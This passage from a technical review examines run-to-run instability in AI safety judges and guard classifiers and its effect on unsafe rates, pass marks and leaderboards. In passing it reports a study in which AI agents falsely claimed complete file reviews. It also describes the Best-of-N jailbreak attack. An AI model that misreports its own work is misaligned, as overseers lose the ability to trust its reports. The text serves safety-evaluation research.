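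The call to the judge may also fail, for example because the connection drops. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one grading script counts such an error as "safe", and the researchers note that this could make a model look safer than it is. They did not save the number of errors. If 2% of calls fail at random, a reply that the judge always considers unsafe has an unsafe share of 98%, and two runs will disagree about it 3.9% of the time. The errors also lower the measured unsafe rate. With no other mistakes, a true rate of 10% would come out as 9.8%.

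Formatting problems can cause more disagreement between runs than real changes of verdict. When Zhu and Zhang ran a judge on their own server, 98.7% of the well-formed rankings matched between runs. The figure dropped to 92.8% when they also counted malformed answers as disagreements, so most of the apparent instability came from answers that the program couldn't use. Malformed answers aren't always random. One DeepSeek model returned the same unusable answer to one request in all ten runs.

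*Same Input, Different Scores* (2026), a study of judge scores in business software, recommends robust parsing alongside monitoring and human review. For a safety evaluation, robust parsing would at least mean counting failed and unreadable answers separately. A failed call doesn't show whether the reply was safe, and it shouldn't count as an uncertain verdict either, since repeating the call will usually produce a verdict.

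### How often safety judges change their verdicts

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports much more stable verdicts than those on Tamba's borderline items. In the re-judging described earlier, 91.1% of its 774 items received the same label all eight times. Each item was a file review by an AI agent that had not opened all the files it was supposed to check, and the judge decided whether the agent had admitted this, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review.

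In 43 of the 69 reviews with mixed verdicts, the verdicts differed on whether the review failed to mention the gap or falsely claimed to be complete. The study counts both as misleading, so these changes did not affect its main result. The share of misleading reviews was 80.4% with the original verdicts and averaged 81.1% after re-judging. If the study had reported only false claims, the same changes would have affected its headline figure.

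Temperature control cannot explain why this judge was so much more stable than Tamba's, because the judge was Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two models that Tamba names as having no temperature setting. The choice of items probably matters most. Tamba's seven items were close calls, whereas the 774 included every incomplete review in the study, even the obvious ones. Any seven items picked from the 69 with mixed verdicts would all have been unstable too.

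The rubric also left less room for interpretation. The judge received a list of the files whose contents the agent had and hadn't seen, to compare with the agent's report. A grader deciding whether a locksmith's explanation amounts to usable instructions has no such list. The judge was also a strong model at a high reasoning setting, while Tamba's tests covered three tiers of model. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes.

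Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran a test closer to an ordinary safety evaluation. They collected 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm, and asked eleven judge models which answer in each pair was safer. At temperature zero, eight of the judges changed between zero and 1.6% of their votes from run to run. The other three were GPT-4 Turbo (5.7%), Llama 3 70B (4.2%) and GPT-4o (3.1%). Larger models were not always more stable, since GPT-4o changed about twice as many votes as the smaller GPT-4o mini. The judges are all from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking of models is out of date.

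The changed votes largely canceled out, and no model's win rate moved by more than 0.6 percentage points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the changes to batching, but they add that such small noise can only change a vote if the judge rates the two answers almost equally. If so, a changed vote may mean that the two answers really are about equally safe. The two-run disagreement in the overclaiming study, 3% to 4%, is in the same range, as are most of the baseline rates that Weng and colleagues measured. Disagreement of a few percent is therefore typical on items that nobody selected for difficulty.

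Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report the "self-consistency" of safety judges, by which they mean whether a judge's verdict stays the same when the same reply is presented in six languages or in differently worded versions. For replies that gave advice in fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts agreed across languages 80% of the time, compared with 94% for replies about violence and similar harms. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of this disagreement may be re-run noise, and the figures cannot be used as flip rates for identical runs.

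The study also shows that a stable judge is not necessarily a good one. GPT-4o mini's safety verdicts on the advice agreed 100% of the time because it gave every reply the same label. Command-A's verdicts agreed 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Changes in the tested model's replies

Re-running a grader on stored replies leaves out variation in the replies themselves. Larsen studied that variation using 876 harmful requests and four small open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. In the October 2026 revision of the study, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The range was 5% to 12% for the five answers at temperature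 zero and 13% to 24% for the five at temperature 1.

Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen merged the three labels into two, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% if they counted as safe.

Some of the label changes came from the judge. Larsen found them by looking at requests to which a model gave exactly the same answer all five times at temperature zero, since only the judge could have caused any difference in those labels. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B, but to 9 of 154, or 5.8%, for Qwen 2.5 7B. So at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen seemed to change its behavior at temperature zero were false alarms.

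The true number could be much higher. If the judge were equally unstable on all 876 requests, it alone would produce about 51 mixed results. This projection is rough, because requests that always get the same answer may be unusually easy or hard to grade. Still, the 5% to 12% range doesn't measure only the tested models' instability.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* shows the opposite risk, that a stable judge can make it easy to miss an unstable model. The researchers compared a baseline model with three further-trained versions. They collected one greedy answer to each of 200 prompts, then repeated this with the same model files. In the first round, the version trained with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO gave 20 unsafe answers and the baseline gave 14. In the second round, the GRPO version came out safer than the baseline.

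Grading the second round's saved answers five more times suggested that the judge graded consistently, but could not have exposed the problem because every re-run used the same unrepresentative set of answers. The researchers switched to eight answers per prompt for their main analysis.

### What each remedy fixes

The easiest remedy is to choose settings explicitly. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of words, provided that the service accepts the setting and applies it. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a provider's documentation was wrong about how the service handled a parameter. In one, a model exceeded a supposedly hard limit on answer length 39 times over. Briefly testing each setting is therefore safer than relying on the documentation.

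A drawback of greedy decoding is that it hides close calls from the evaluator, because a judge that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.51 will usually return the same label on every run.

Pinned versions (dated model names) protect against a change of weights. They don't prevent changes in the serving system or batch size, and they work only while the provider keeps the version available. It helps to record the model name returned with each answer as well as the one requested, because an alias can start pointing to a different model partway through a study.

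Deterministic inference removes the variation in rounding. Thinking Machines' method always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This slows inference. A test that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, built on this work. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) instead proposes storing a model's weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which makes each rounding error much smaller.

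Evaluators can use these methods only with models they run themselves, which excludes judges such as Claude and GPT. The methods also need testing under realistic conditions. Zhu and Zhang ran an open model in batch-invariant mode and found that 1.3% of the well-formed rankings differed between runs when the server was otherwise idle. With eight streams of other requests in the background, 10.8% differed, which is not much better than the commercial services. They tested only one model on one type of graphics card, and the experiment does not show why the protection failed.

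Even when deterministic inference works, it guarantees the same result only on the same hardware and software. A reply at the threshold will get the same label every time on that setup, but rounding may have determined the label, and a new graphics card could reverse it.

If evaluators store the tested model's replies, they can separate changes in the grader from changes in the model, and other researchers can repeat the grading. They still need several replies to each prompt to measure how much the model varies. If they also store the judge's full output, they can check whether a label changed because the judge reached a different conclusion, the call failed or the program picked out the wrong word.

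## What changes when a classifier is retrained on the same data

The remedies above apply to a grader whose weights stay fixed, but retraining gives a classifier new weights. Developers retrain their guard models to keep them up to date, and outside researchers do it when a developer has released the training data but not the finished model. Even with the same data and settings, the new version will label some items differently.

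### Where the randomness comes from

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a small batch of the labeled examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (Yuan and Zobel, 2025) lists where chance enters this process. The initial weights are random, though a guard built on an existing language model inherits most of its starting weights and usually has random values only in newly added parts, such as the output layer. The software also shuffles the examples, so their order differs between runs. Many models use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them.

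A fixed seed makes all of these choices repeatable, but it doesn't control the arithmetic. Thinking Machines found that the timing of a graphics chip's processors doesn't affect a finished model's answers. But training involves further calculations, and Yuan and Zobel list the chip's scheduling among the things that vary.

Training can magnify a tiny difference. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeated Summers and Dinneen's experiment of changing a single bit in a network's starting weights. The changed network disagreed with the original about as much as one trained from a different seed, although Jordan found that this depends on the length of training. One rounding difference early in training could therefore have the same effect as a new seed. Yuan and Zobel cite researchers who fixed the seed and every other random component and got identical results on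 one machine but could not reproduce them on another.

Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about which source of randomness matters most. In Jordan's summary of earlier work, one study found that fixing the order of the examples made no difference, while another found that the order mattered more than the initial weights. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights or only in the order of the examples. The first kind of pair disagreed on 30.7% of test images and the second on 30.2%. Since either source alone caused this much disagreement, removing just one probably wouldn't reduce it much.

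Some simpler classifiers come out the same each time they are retrained on the same data. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an item by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. With the usual penalty on large weights, it has a single best set of weights, and a deterministic solver finds that set every time. A neural network has many sets of weights that work about equally well, and which one a training run finds depends on chance.

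### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Suppose a guard classifier and its retrained version each label the same 1,000 replies with 92% accuracy. Each makes 80 mistakes, so the number of changed verdicts can range from zero, if they make the same mistakes, to 160, if they have no mistakes in common.

In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues defined "churn" as the share of items on which two classifiers give different predictions. They were studying product updates, and pointed out that replacing a 90% accurate classifier with a 91% accurate one could change anywhere from 1% to 19% of the predictions. Churn can also be measured between two training runs on the same data, where it is the two-run disagreement averaged over the test items.

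In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured how retraining RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, affects its accuracy and its individual predictions. They trained it five times on each of several language tasks, changing only the random seed. On one task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy averaged 92.0% with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, but two versions typically disagreed on 4% of the items.

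Jordan trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier and recorded which test images each one got right. Of these networks, 36.2% got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If the two results were unrelated, 22.0% should get both right, and 21.8% did. Errors on different images vary almost independently between networks, so gains on some images largely cancel losses on others, and overall accuracy can stay steady.

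A developer gains little by training many versions and keeping the one with the best test score. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of networks that did best on one half. On the other half, those networks were only 0.02 percentage points better than average, because their random seeds had just happened to suit the particular images in the first half.

### One hundred versions of a medical risk model

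In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) compared logistic regression with neural networks. They trained each model 100 times and applied all 100 versions to the same 10,000 test cases. In one condition, every version got a new training sample. In the other, all versions got the same sample and only the seed changed. Their "empirical decision flip rate" is the two-run disagreement, the share of pairs of versions that place a person on different sides of a decision threshold.

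They began with simulated patients, whose true risk is known, and a threshold of about 0.53. When the training sample had 5,000 cases, every model was about 74% accurate. For people with a true risk between 0.5 and 0.6, the flip rates were:

| Model | New data each time | Same data, new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 11.6% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 14.2% | 13.4% |
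| Neural network, 281 parameters | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| Neural network, 33,841 parameters | 17.3% | 11.1% |

Miller and Blume conclude that changing the seed can cause about as much instability in a flexible model as a new training sample. Their figures support this only for the larger sample of 5,000 cases, where changing the seed produced nearly two thirds as many flips in the bigger network as new data did. With 500 cases, it produced about a fifth as many (8.3% against 40.4%), because small samples can differ a lot from one another.

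The table also shows that logistic regression isn't always stable. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, it changed almost as many decisions on the same data as on new data, probably because the random batches keep the weights moving around the best solution. So the stability of the first model in the table came from its solver as much as from its simplicity.

Nearly all the flips occurred close to the threshold. With 5,000 cases and fixed data, no model had a flip rate above 0.1% for people whose true risk was below 0.4 or above 0.6. Miller and Blume then used data from a trial of heart attack patients, about 7% of whom died within 30 days, and set the threshold at 7% risk. The neural networks' estimates varied most for the patients at highest risk. As in the noisy-score model, this variation rarely changed a decision because it was small relative to those patients' distance from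 the threshold.

In one case, that model is exact. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, studied training methods that add random noise to protect the people in the data. For logistic regression with normally distributed noise added to the finished weights, they prove that

q = Φ(s / (σ‖x‖))

where s is the item's score before its conversion to the 0-to-1 scale, σ is the noise in each weight and ‖x‖ is the length of the list of numbers that describes the item, taken as a vector. On this scale the threshold is zero, so s is the margin, and σ‖x‖ is the noise in the score. Unlike in the simple model, the noise can differ from item to item.

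Kulynych and colleagues also calculated how many retrainings a reliable measurement needs. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of items, so a moderate number of runs is enough for a large benchmark. They report disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, so their figures are twice the rate at which two runs disagree.

### When disagreement equals error

A guard classifier's error rate predicts how many verdicts will change when someone retrains it, provided that the votes of many trained versions are calibrated. Among the items that 80% of the versions call unsafe, for example, 80% must really be unsafe, and the same match must hold for every other percentage. This calibration applies to the versions' combined votes, not to the score of any one version.

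Take 100 items with an 80% vote, so that 80 are unsafe and 20 are safe. A randomly chosen version calls each item unsafe with a probability of 0.8. On average it misses 16 of the 80 unsafe items and wrongly flags 16 of the 20 safe ones, which makes 32 errors. Two randomly chosen versions disagree about each item with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. In general, with a share q of votes for "unsafe":

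expected error = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q) = expected two-run disagreement

The share of verdicts that change equals the error rate for every value of q, so the two are also equal across the whole test set. Jiang and colleagues proved this, including for more than two labels. A guard with an 8% error rate would therefore change about 8% of its verdicts. Of the 80 mistakes it makes on 1,000 items, the retrained version would repeat about 40, correct the other 40 and make about 40 new ones.

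The same proof applies to a single model that draws its labels at random from calibrated probabilities. A prompted judge that labels this way would give a different label on a re-run as often as it gives a wrong one.

Jordan used the calibration condition to show that, with two labels and n test items, the variance in accuracy between training runs is approximately error/(2n). For an error rate of 8% and 1,000 items, this gives a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, even though 80 verdicts change between two runs. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-label image tasks, where it predicted the variation almost perfectly.

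In practice, the error rate and the disagreement rate are only approximately equal. When Jiang and colleagues trained image classifiers on the same data, the error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. In the experiment that varied only the initial weights, the error rate was 33.7% and the disagreement rate was 30.7%. They also proved that the gap between the two can't be larger than a measure of how far the votes are from being calibrated.

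Language classifiers are a closer comparison for safety graders, and the results of Zhou and colleagues fit the equality less well. Each of these six tasks has two possible answers:

| Task | Average error | Standard deviation of accuracy | Two-run disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 5.5% | 0.2 points | 3.2% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 8.0% | 0.1 points | 4.0% |
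| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 15.0% | 0.2 points | 5.2% |
| Does a word have the same meaning twice? (WiC) | 31.6% | 2.8 points | 20.9% |
| Is a proposed answer correct? (MultiRC) | 21.0% | 12.2 points | 23.8% |
| Which cause or effect is more plausible? (COPA) | 26.8% | 12.8 points | 32.4% |

Where training was stable, the versions disagreed with each other much less often than they were wrong. On the yes-or-no questions, two versions gave the same wrong answer to about 12% of items, so each repeated roughly four fifths of the other's mistakes. If disagreement matched error, as the equality predicts, each would have repeated only half. All five versions started from the same pretrained model, which may have led them to make the same mistakes. Wrong labels in the test set would also add shared errors, because every version that answered those items correctly would be marked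 wrong. A guard that behaved like the QQP classifier would have an 8% error rate, but retraining it would change only 4% of its verdicts.

On the last two tasks, accuracy varied widely between seeds, and disagreement was higher than error. If one run fails to learn the task, it will disagree with the successful runs on many items. Training settings can greatly affect this variation. Yuan and Zobel trained RoBERTa on the same yes-or-no questions with 100 seeds, without tuning the settings for it. Its accuracy averaged 64%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, whereas Zhou and colleagues got 85%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 59% of the correct answers are "yes", so many of the 100 runs probably learned to do little more than answer "yes".

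The equality can also fail on unfamiliar material. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an evaluator would most want to use disagreement to estimate error. Checking the calibration requires correct labels, and with those the evaluator could measure the error directly. If a new style of jailbreak appears, all the retrained versions of a safety grader might miss it, and they would then agree perfectly while being wrong.

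### What is known about retrained safety classifiers

No published study appears to report how often two runs disagree when a guard model is retrained from scratch on the same data. In the closest measurement, *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues fine-tuned toxicity classifiers with different seeds and found that the decision could change for about 30% of the texts. This figure counts every text on which the versions were not unanimous, so the disagreement between two runs must be lower. Human annotators had labeled some of the disputed texts unanimously, so human agreement was again a poor guide to which verdicts are likely to change. The classifiers also disagreed more often about texts that mentioned LGBTQ topics than about texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist.

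Developers of guard models have reported how much the F1 score varies between training runs, which is much less informative than the number of verdicts that change. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guard trained with three seeds. Its F1 score for classifying prompts had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1.1 points, depending on the training and test data, and the paper calls the guard stable on this basis. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports the same kind of check for another guard. An F1 score can stay steady while many verdicts change, just as accuracy can. Both teams could have counted the changed verdicts from predictions they already had.

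In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 examples to adapt it to a new mix of harmful content. They did this five times, changing only the random seed. Recall, the share of unsafe items that the guard catches, differed by 4.9 percentage points between the best and worst seeds. The seed also determined whether the guard stayed within their limit on wrongly blocked safe items, which four of the five versions exceeded.

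Recall may have varied more between runs than independent errors can explain. It averaged 82.5% on a pool with 678 unsafe items, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, whereas independent errors would give at most 1.5. Some seeds may have produced a guard that was stricter overall, although five runs are too few to be sure.

Their results also give a rough upper limit on disagreement for ordinary content. On a separate set of 1,290 items, fine-tuning changed between 7 and 16 verdicts, depending on the seed. Two fine-tuned versions can disagree only on items that at least one of them changed, so they differed on at most 32 items, or 2.5%. Training a new guard from scratch would probably change more verdicts than this light adjustment to an existing one.

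Retraining the tested model can also change its safety score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning a small Llama model five times on the same data. In the most extreme case, the model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Part of that difference came from random word choice in the replies.

### What frozen weights fix

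A guard classifier varies in this way only when someone retrains it, so the variation disappears if the developer publishes the finished weights and threshold and evaluators use them unchanged. Publishing the data, code and seed is not enough, because retraining on another machine may produce a different classifier. Evaluators who fine-tune their own grader can save its weights and use the same copy for every model they compare.

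A classifier with frozen weights labels a close call the same way every time, but that label may still have depended on chance during training. Suppose 60 out of 100 training runs would produce a guard that labels the locksmith reply unsafe. If the developer publishes one of those 60 guards, every evaluator will get "unsafe" every time and will not see that the other 40 guards would have labeled it "safe". A developer can find such items by training several versions before release, and could then withhold a verdict where the versions disagree.

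New attacks will eventually force developers to update their guards. Developers can measure the resulting churn by running the old and new versions on the same stored replies, and they don't need correct labels to do this. Cormier and colleagues also proposed reducing churn by training the new classifier partly on the old one's predictions wherever those were right. This lowered churn without hurting accuracy in their tests, although they warn that there is often a trade-off between the two.

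Sandoval and Topcu usually freeze the guard's weights and train a small logistic regression layer that uses the guard's internal state to reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. They fine-tune the guard itself only if this fails. When they did fine-tune it, adding the layer still reduced the standard deviation of recall across the five seeds from 1.9 points to 0.4.

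## What changed verdicts do to reported rates and pass marks

Most readers of a safety evaluation see only an unsafe rate, a grade or a place in a ranking. These usually change much less between runs than the individual verdicts do, because changes in opposite directions cancel. In Yorke's unchanged re-runs, 21.2% of the outcomes changed, but the overall score moved by only about a point. Some kinds of change don't cancel, though, and if the pass mark is close to the measured rate, the overall result can be as unstable as a borderline verdict.

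### Why totals move less than verdicts

Count an unsafe verdict as 1 and a safe one as 0. Over many runs, an item's verdicts average q, its unsafe share, and their variance is q(1 − q). If the items vary independently of one another, their variances add up. The rate is the number of unsafe verdicts divided by n, the number of items, so

variance of the unsafe rate = Σ q(1 − q) / n²

where Σ means the sum over all items. An item that gets the same verdict every time adds nothing to the sum, and an item with q = 0.5 adds the most, 0.25.

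Two runs disagree on an item with probability 2q(1 − q), so the sum of q(1 − q) over all items is half the average number of verdicts that differ between two runs. If d is the share of verdicts that differ, the standard deviation of the rate is √(d/(2n)), which an evaluator can estimate roughly from just two runs. The variance, d/(2n), matches Jordan's formula for retrained classifiers, error/(2n), when disagreement equals error.

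If two identical runs disagree on 3% of verdicts, the standard deviation of the reported rate is 1.7 percentage points for 50 responses, 0.55 for 500 and 0.17 for 5,000. A larger test has more changed verdicts, but changes in opposite directions cancel more completely.

Measured totals are fairly steady too. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), six judges repeatedly checked whether AI coding agents had met specific requirements, and the standard deviation of each judge's overall accuracy was between 0.25 and 1.08 points. *MTMCS-Bench* reports that when identical outputs were scored three times, the variation was small compared with the differences between the tested models.

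Average scores can be fairly steady across runs and still too noisy to separate similar models. In a test for *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one judge scored 200 examples per task ten times. The error bars were narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the gaps between models ranked next to each other. *MÖVE* recommends reading the ranking as a few broad tiers.

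### A model on the pass mark

Suppose a grader labels 500 responses. It always calls 10 of them unsafe and 460 of them safe. The other 30 resemble the locksmith reply, and the grader calls each of these unsafe in half of its runs.

On average, the grader flags the 10 clear cases and 15 of the 30 borderline ones, for a total of 25 responses, or 5.0%. Only the borderline verdicts change between runs, so the count has a variance of 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 and a standard deviation of 2.7 responses, or 0.55 percentage points. About 96% of runs give a rate between 4.0% and 6.0%.

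Two runs give different verdicts on 15 responses on average. Most of these changes cancel out, so the two totals typically differ by about 3 responses, or 0.6 points. If all 15 changed in the same direction, the rate would move by 3 points.

If the pass mark is "at most 5%", the model passes when the grader flags no more than 15 of the 30 borderline responses. The grader flags exactly 15 in 14.4% of runs, fewer in 42.8% and more in 42.8%, so the model passes in about 57% of runs. The probability that two runs give different results is 2 × 0.572 × 0.428, or 49%. With a pass mark of "below 5%", the same model would pass in only 43% of runs.

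The pass mark turns a rate into a pass or fail, just as the grader's threshold turns a score into a verdict. How often the result changes between runs depends on the distance between the expected rate and the pass mark, relative to the noise. With a pass mark of 6%, this model would pass in 98% of runs, although just as many individual verdicts would change.

*AILuminate* has several such limits. Its top grade, Excellent, requires an unsafe rate of no more than 0.1%, which would allow one unsafe verdict on a test of 1,000 responses. The other grades depend on the ratio of the model's unsafe rate to that of a reference system, which MLCommons derives from the best-scoring small open models. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns Very Good, below 1.5 earns Good, and below 3 earns Fair. If the reference rate were 3.3%, the line between Good and Fair would be 4.95%. The model in the example would then be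 graded Good in 43% of runs and Fair in 57%, even if the reference rate did not vary.

### Noise from the grader and noise from the prompts

Ayyagari tested how much re-runs affect published rankings, using fixed answers from ten models on three leaderboards, none of which measures safety. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares each answer with one from an older model. On MT-Bench, it rates each answer from 1 to 10. Four judges scored the answers ten times at temperature zero, though one did not finish AlpacaEval 2. On the two comparison leaderboards, the judge that changed the fewest verdicts was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the one that changed the most was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

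With the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 5% of verdicts differed between two runs, but the ranking hardly changed. The top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs of both comparison leaderboards. No model went from beating the older model overall to losing to it. Lower down, two Llama models with nearly equal scores switched order in four of the ten AlpacaEval runs.

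The other judges' rankings were less stable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which hardly ever changed a verdict, produced a different top five in at least 36% of pairs, because the fifth and sixth models were almost tied. A cutoff in a ranking is another threshold, and a very small amount of noise can move a model across it. Yorke's three identical runs ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

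Ayyagari then compared the judge's noise with the effect of the choice of prompts. A different set of 500 prompts, equally good, would have given somewhat different scores. To simulate this, Ayyagari repeatedly drew prompts at random from the benchmark and used one of the ten verdicts for each. Two neighbors in the ranking counted as unresolved if their order held in fewer than 95% of the simulated leaderboards. There are nine pairs of neighbors among ten models, and on Arena-Hard the numbers of unresolved pairs were:

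| Judge | Only the prompts vary | Only the judge's runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The judge's noise alone was enough to make three or four pairs impossible to tell apart, but the choice of prompts had already done this to nearly all of them. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would therefore not have separated most of the neighbors.

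*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from Anthropic, gives the formulas for separating these two kinds of noise. It treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from all the prompts the evaluator could have used. The score's variance is then the sum of two parts, one from the choice of prompts and one from randomness between runs on the same prompt. Repeating the test shrinks only the second part.

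In the 500-response example, the standard deviation from both sources is √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or 0.97 points. The grader accounts for about a third of the variance. Averaging unlimited grading runs would remove that third, but would lower the standard deviation only to 0.81 points. A single run at 5.0% has a 95% interval from 3.1% to 6.9%. For the whole interval to lie below a 5% pass mark, the measured rate would have to be about 3.4% or lower, which is at most 17 responses out of 500.

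This interval assumes that the prompts are unrelated. Jailbreak tests often apply many attacks to the same original request, and a grader that has trouble judging one version will probably have trouble with the others. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related items. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large.

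Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Ayyagari's result seems to contradict this because Ayyagari varied only the judge's verdicts, while Wang's models wrote new answers each time. The tested models' answers are probably a larger source of noise than the judge.

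If the pass mark applies to a fixed list of prompts, only differences between runs can change the result. But an evaluator who makes claims about how safely the model behaves on other prompts also needs to account for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which re-running the same list can't measure.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs of the judge for any published leaderboard. That is enough to measure the stability of a total, but not of a single item. If an item gets the same verdict five times, the 95% interval for how often it would get the other verdict still extends above 40%. Ayyagari's flip rates may be too low, because the study did not prevent the provider from returning stored answers to repeated requests.

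### When the changes don't cancel

The variance formula assumes that verdicts change independently. Suppose all 30 borderline responses raise the same issue, such as whether a general explanation counts as instructions, and the grader decides it the same way for all of them within each run. The unsafe rate would then be 2% in half the runs and 8% in the other half. The average would still be 5.0%, but the standard deviation would be 3 percentage points instead of 0.55.

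If m equally uncertain items have an average correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ compared with independent items. For 30 items, even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes that factor 3.9 and nearly doubles the standard deviation, to 1.08 points.

When a grader with fixed weights labels each item in a separate call, verdict changes on different items are unlikely to be strongly correlated unless something changes for the whole run, such as the model behind an alias. Retraining is riskier because all the new verdicts come from the same new weights, which may make the classifier stricter or more lenient overall. A change of policy can have the same effect, as it did when Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. A larger test set doesn't reduce such a shift, because the added items shift too.

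A grader may also be more accurate on some models' responses than on others'. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several safety judges with 6,642 human labels of responses from four models under different attacks. The judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the response and which attack had produced it. On average, they did only slightly better than chance, but the labelers had seen only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. The "coin flip" in the title refers to the judges' accuracy, not to changes between runs. An error tied to a model's writing style can distort that model's rate in every run.

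Under some scoring rules, wrong verdicts can't cancel out. Best-of-N, one attack covered in the audit, tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and succeeds if the judge flags any of the responses, so a single false alarm counts as a success even if every other verdict is correct. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 harmless responses to one prompt is 63%.

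MLCommons regards wrong verdicts as the largest source of error it has observed in AILuminate, and warns that a model's error band can span several grades. It designed the grader to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, accepting many false alarms. These false alarms inflate the measured rate of unsafe responses for both the tested model and the reference system, so dividing one rate by the other removes much of the bias. This works only to the extent that the grader makes proportionally similar errors on both systems, and the results of *A Coin Flip for Safety* give some reason to doubt that it does.

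On small test sets, even independent changes often don't cancel out. If the earlier example had a tenth as many responses, one would always be judged unsafe, 46 would always be judged safe, and three would be borderline. The unsafe rate would be 2%, 4%, 6% or 8%, depending on the run. The model would pass a 5% limit in half of the runs and reach 8% in one run in eight. AILuminate also grades each hazard category separately, and these grades are noisier than the overall grade because each uses only some of the responses.

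Opposite errors can cancel out in a reported rate, but that doesn't help when somebody acts on a single verdict. If a guard wrongly blocks a user's message, that user gains nothing when it wrongly lets another message through. The same is true when reviewers examine individual flagged responses, or when developers use each verdict as a training label.

### Repeated voting

An evaluator who needs stable verdicts on individual items can run the grader several times and take the majority. With an odd number of votes, k, the probability that the majority says "unsafe" is

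P(unsafe majority) = Σ C(k, j) q^j (1 − q)^(k − j)

where the sum covers every j above k/2, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k. The results depend heavily on q:

| Unsafe share q | "Unsafe" with 3 votes | "Unsafe" with 11 votes | Two single votes disagree | Two 11-vote majorities disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 99.97% | 18% | 0.06% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 99% | 32% | 2% |
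| 0.7 | 78% | 92% | 42% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 75% | 48% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With eleven votes, the majority verdict on an item with q = 0.9 is almost always "unsafe". With q = 0.6, it is "unsafe" only 75% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 65 votes. With q = 0.5, both verdicts remain equally likely however often the grader votes. Voting doesn't help with a frozen classifier, because it repeats the same verdict every time.

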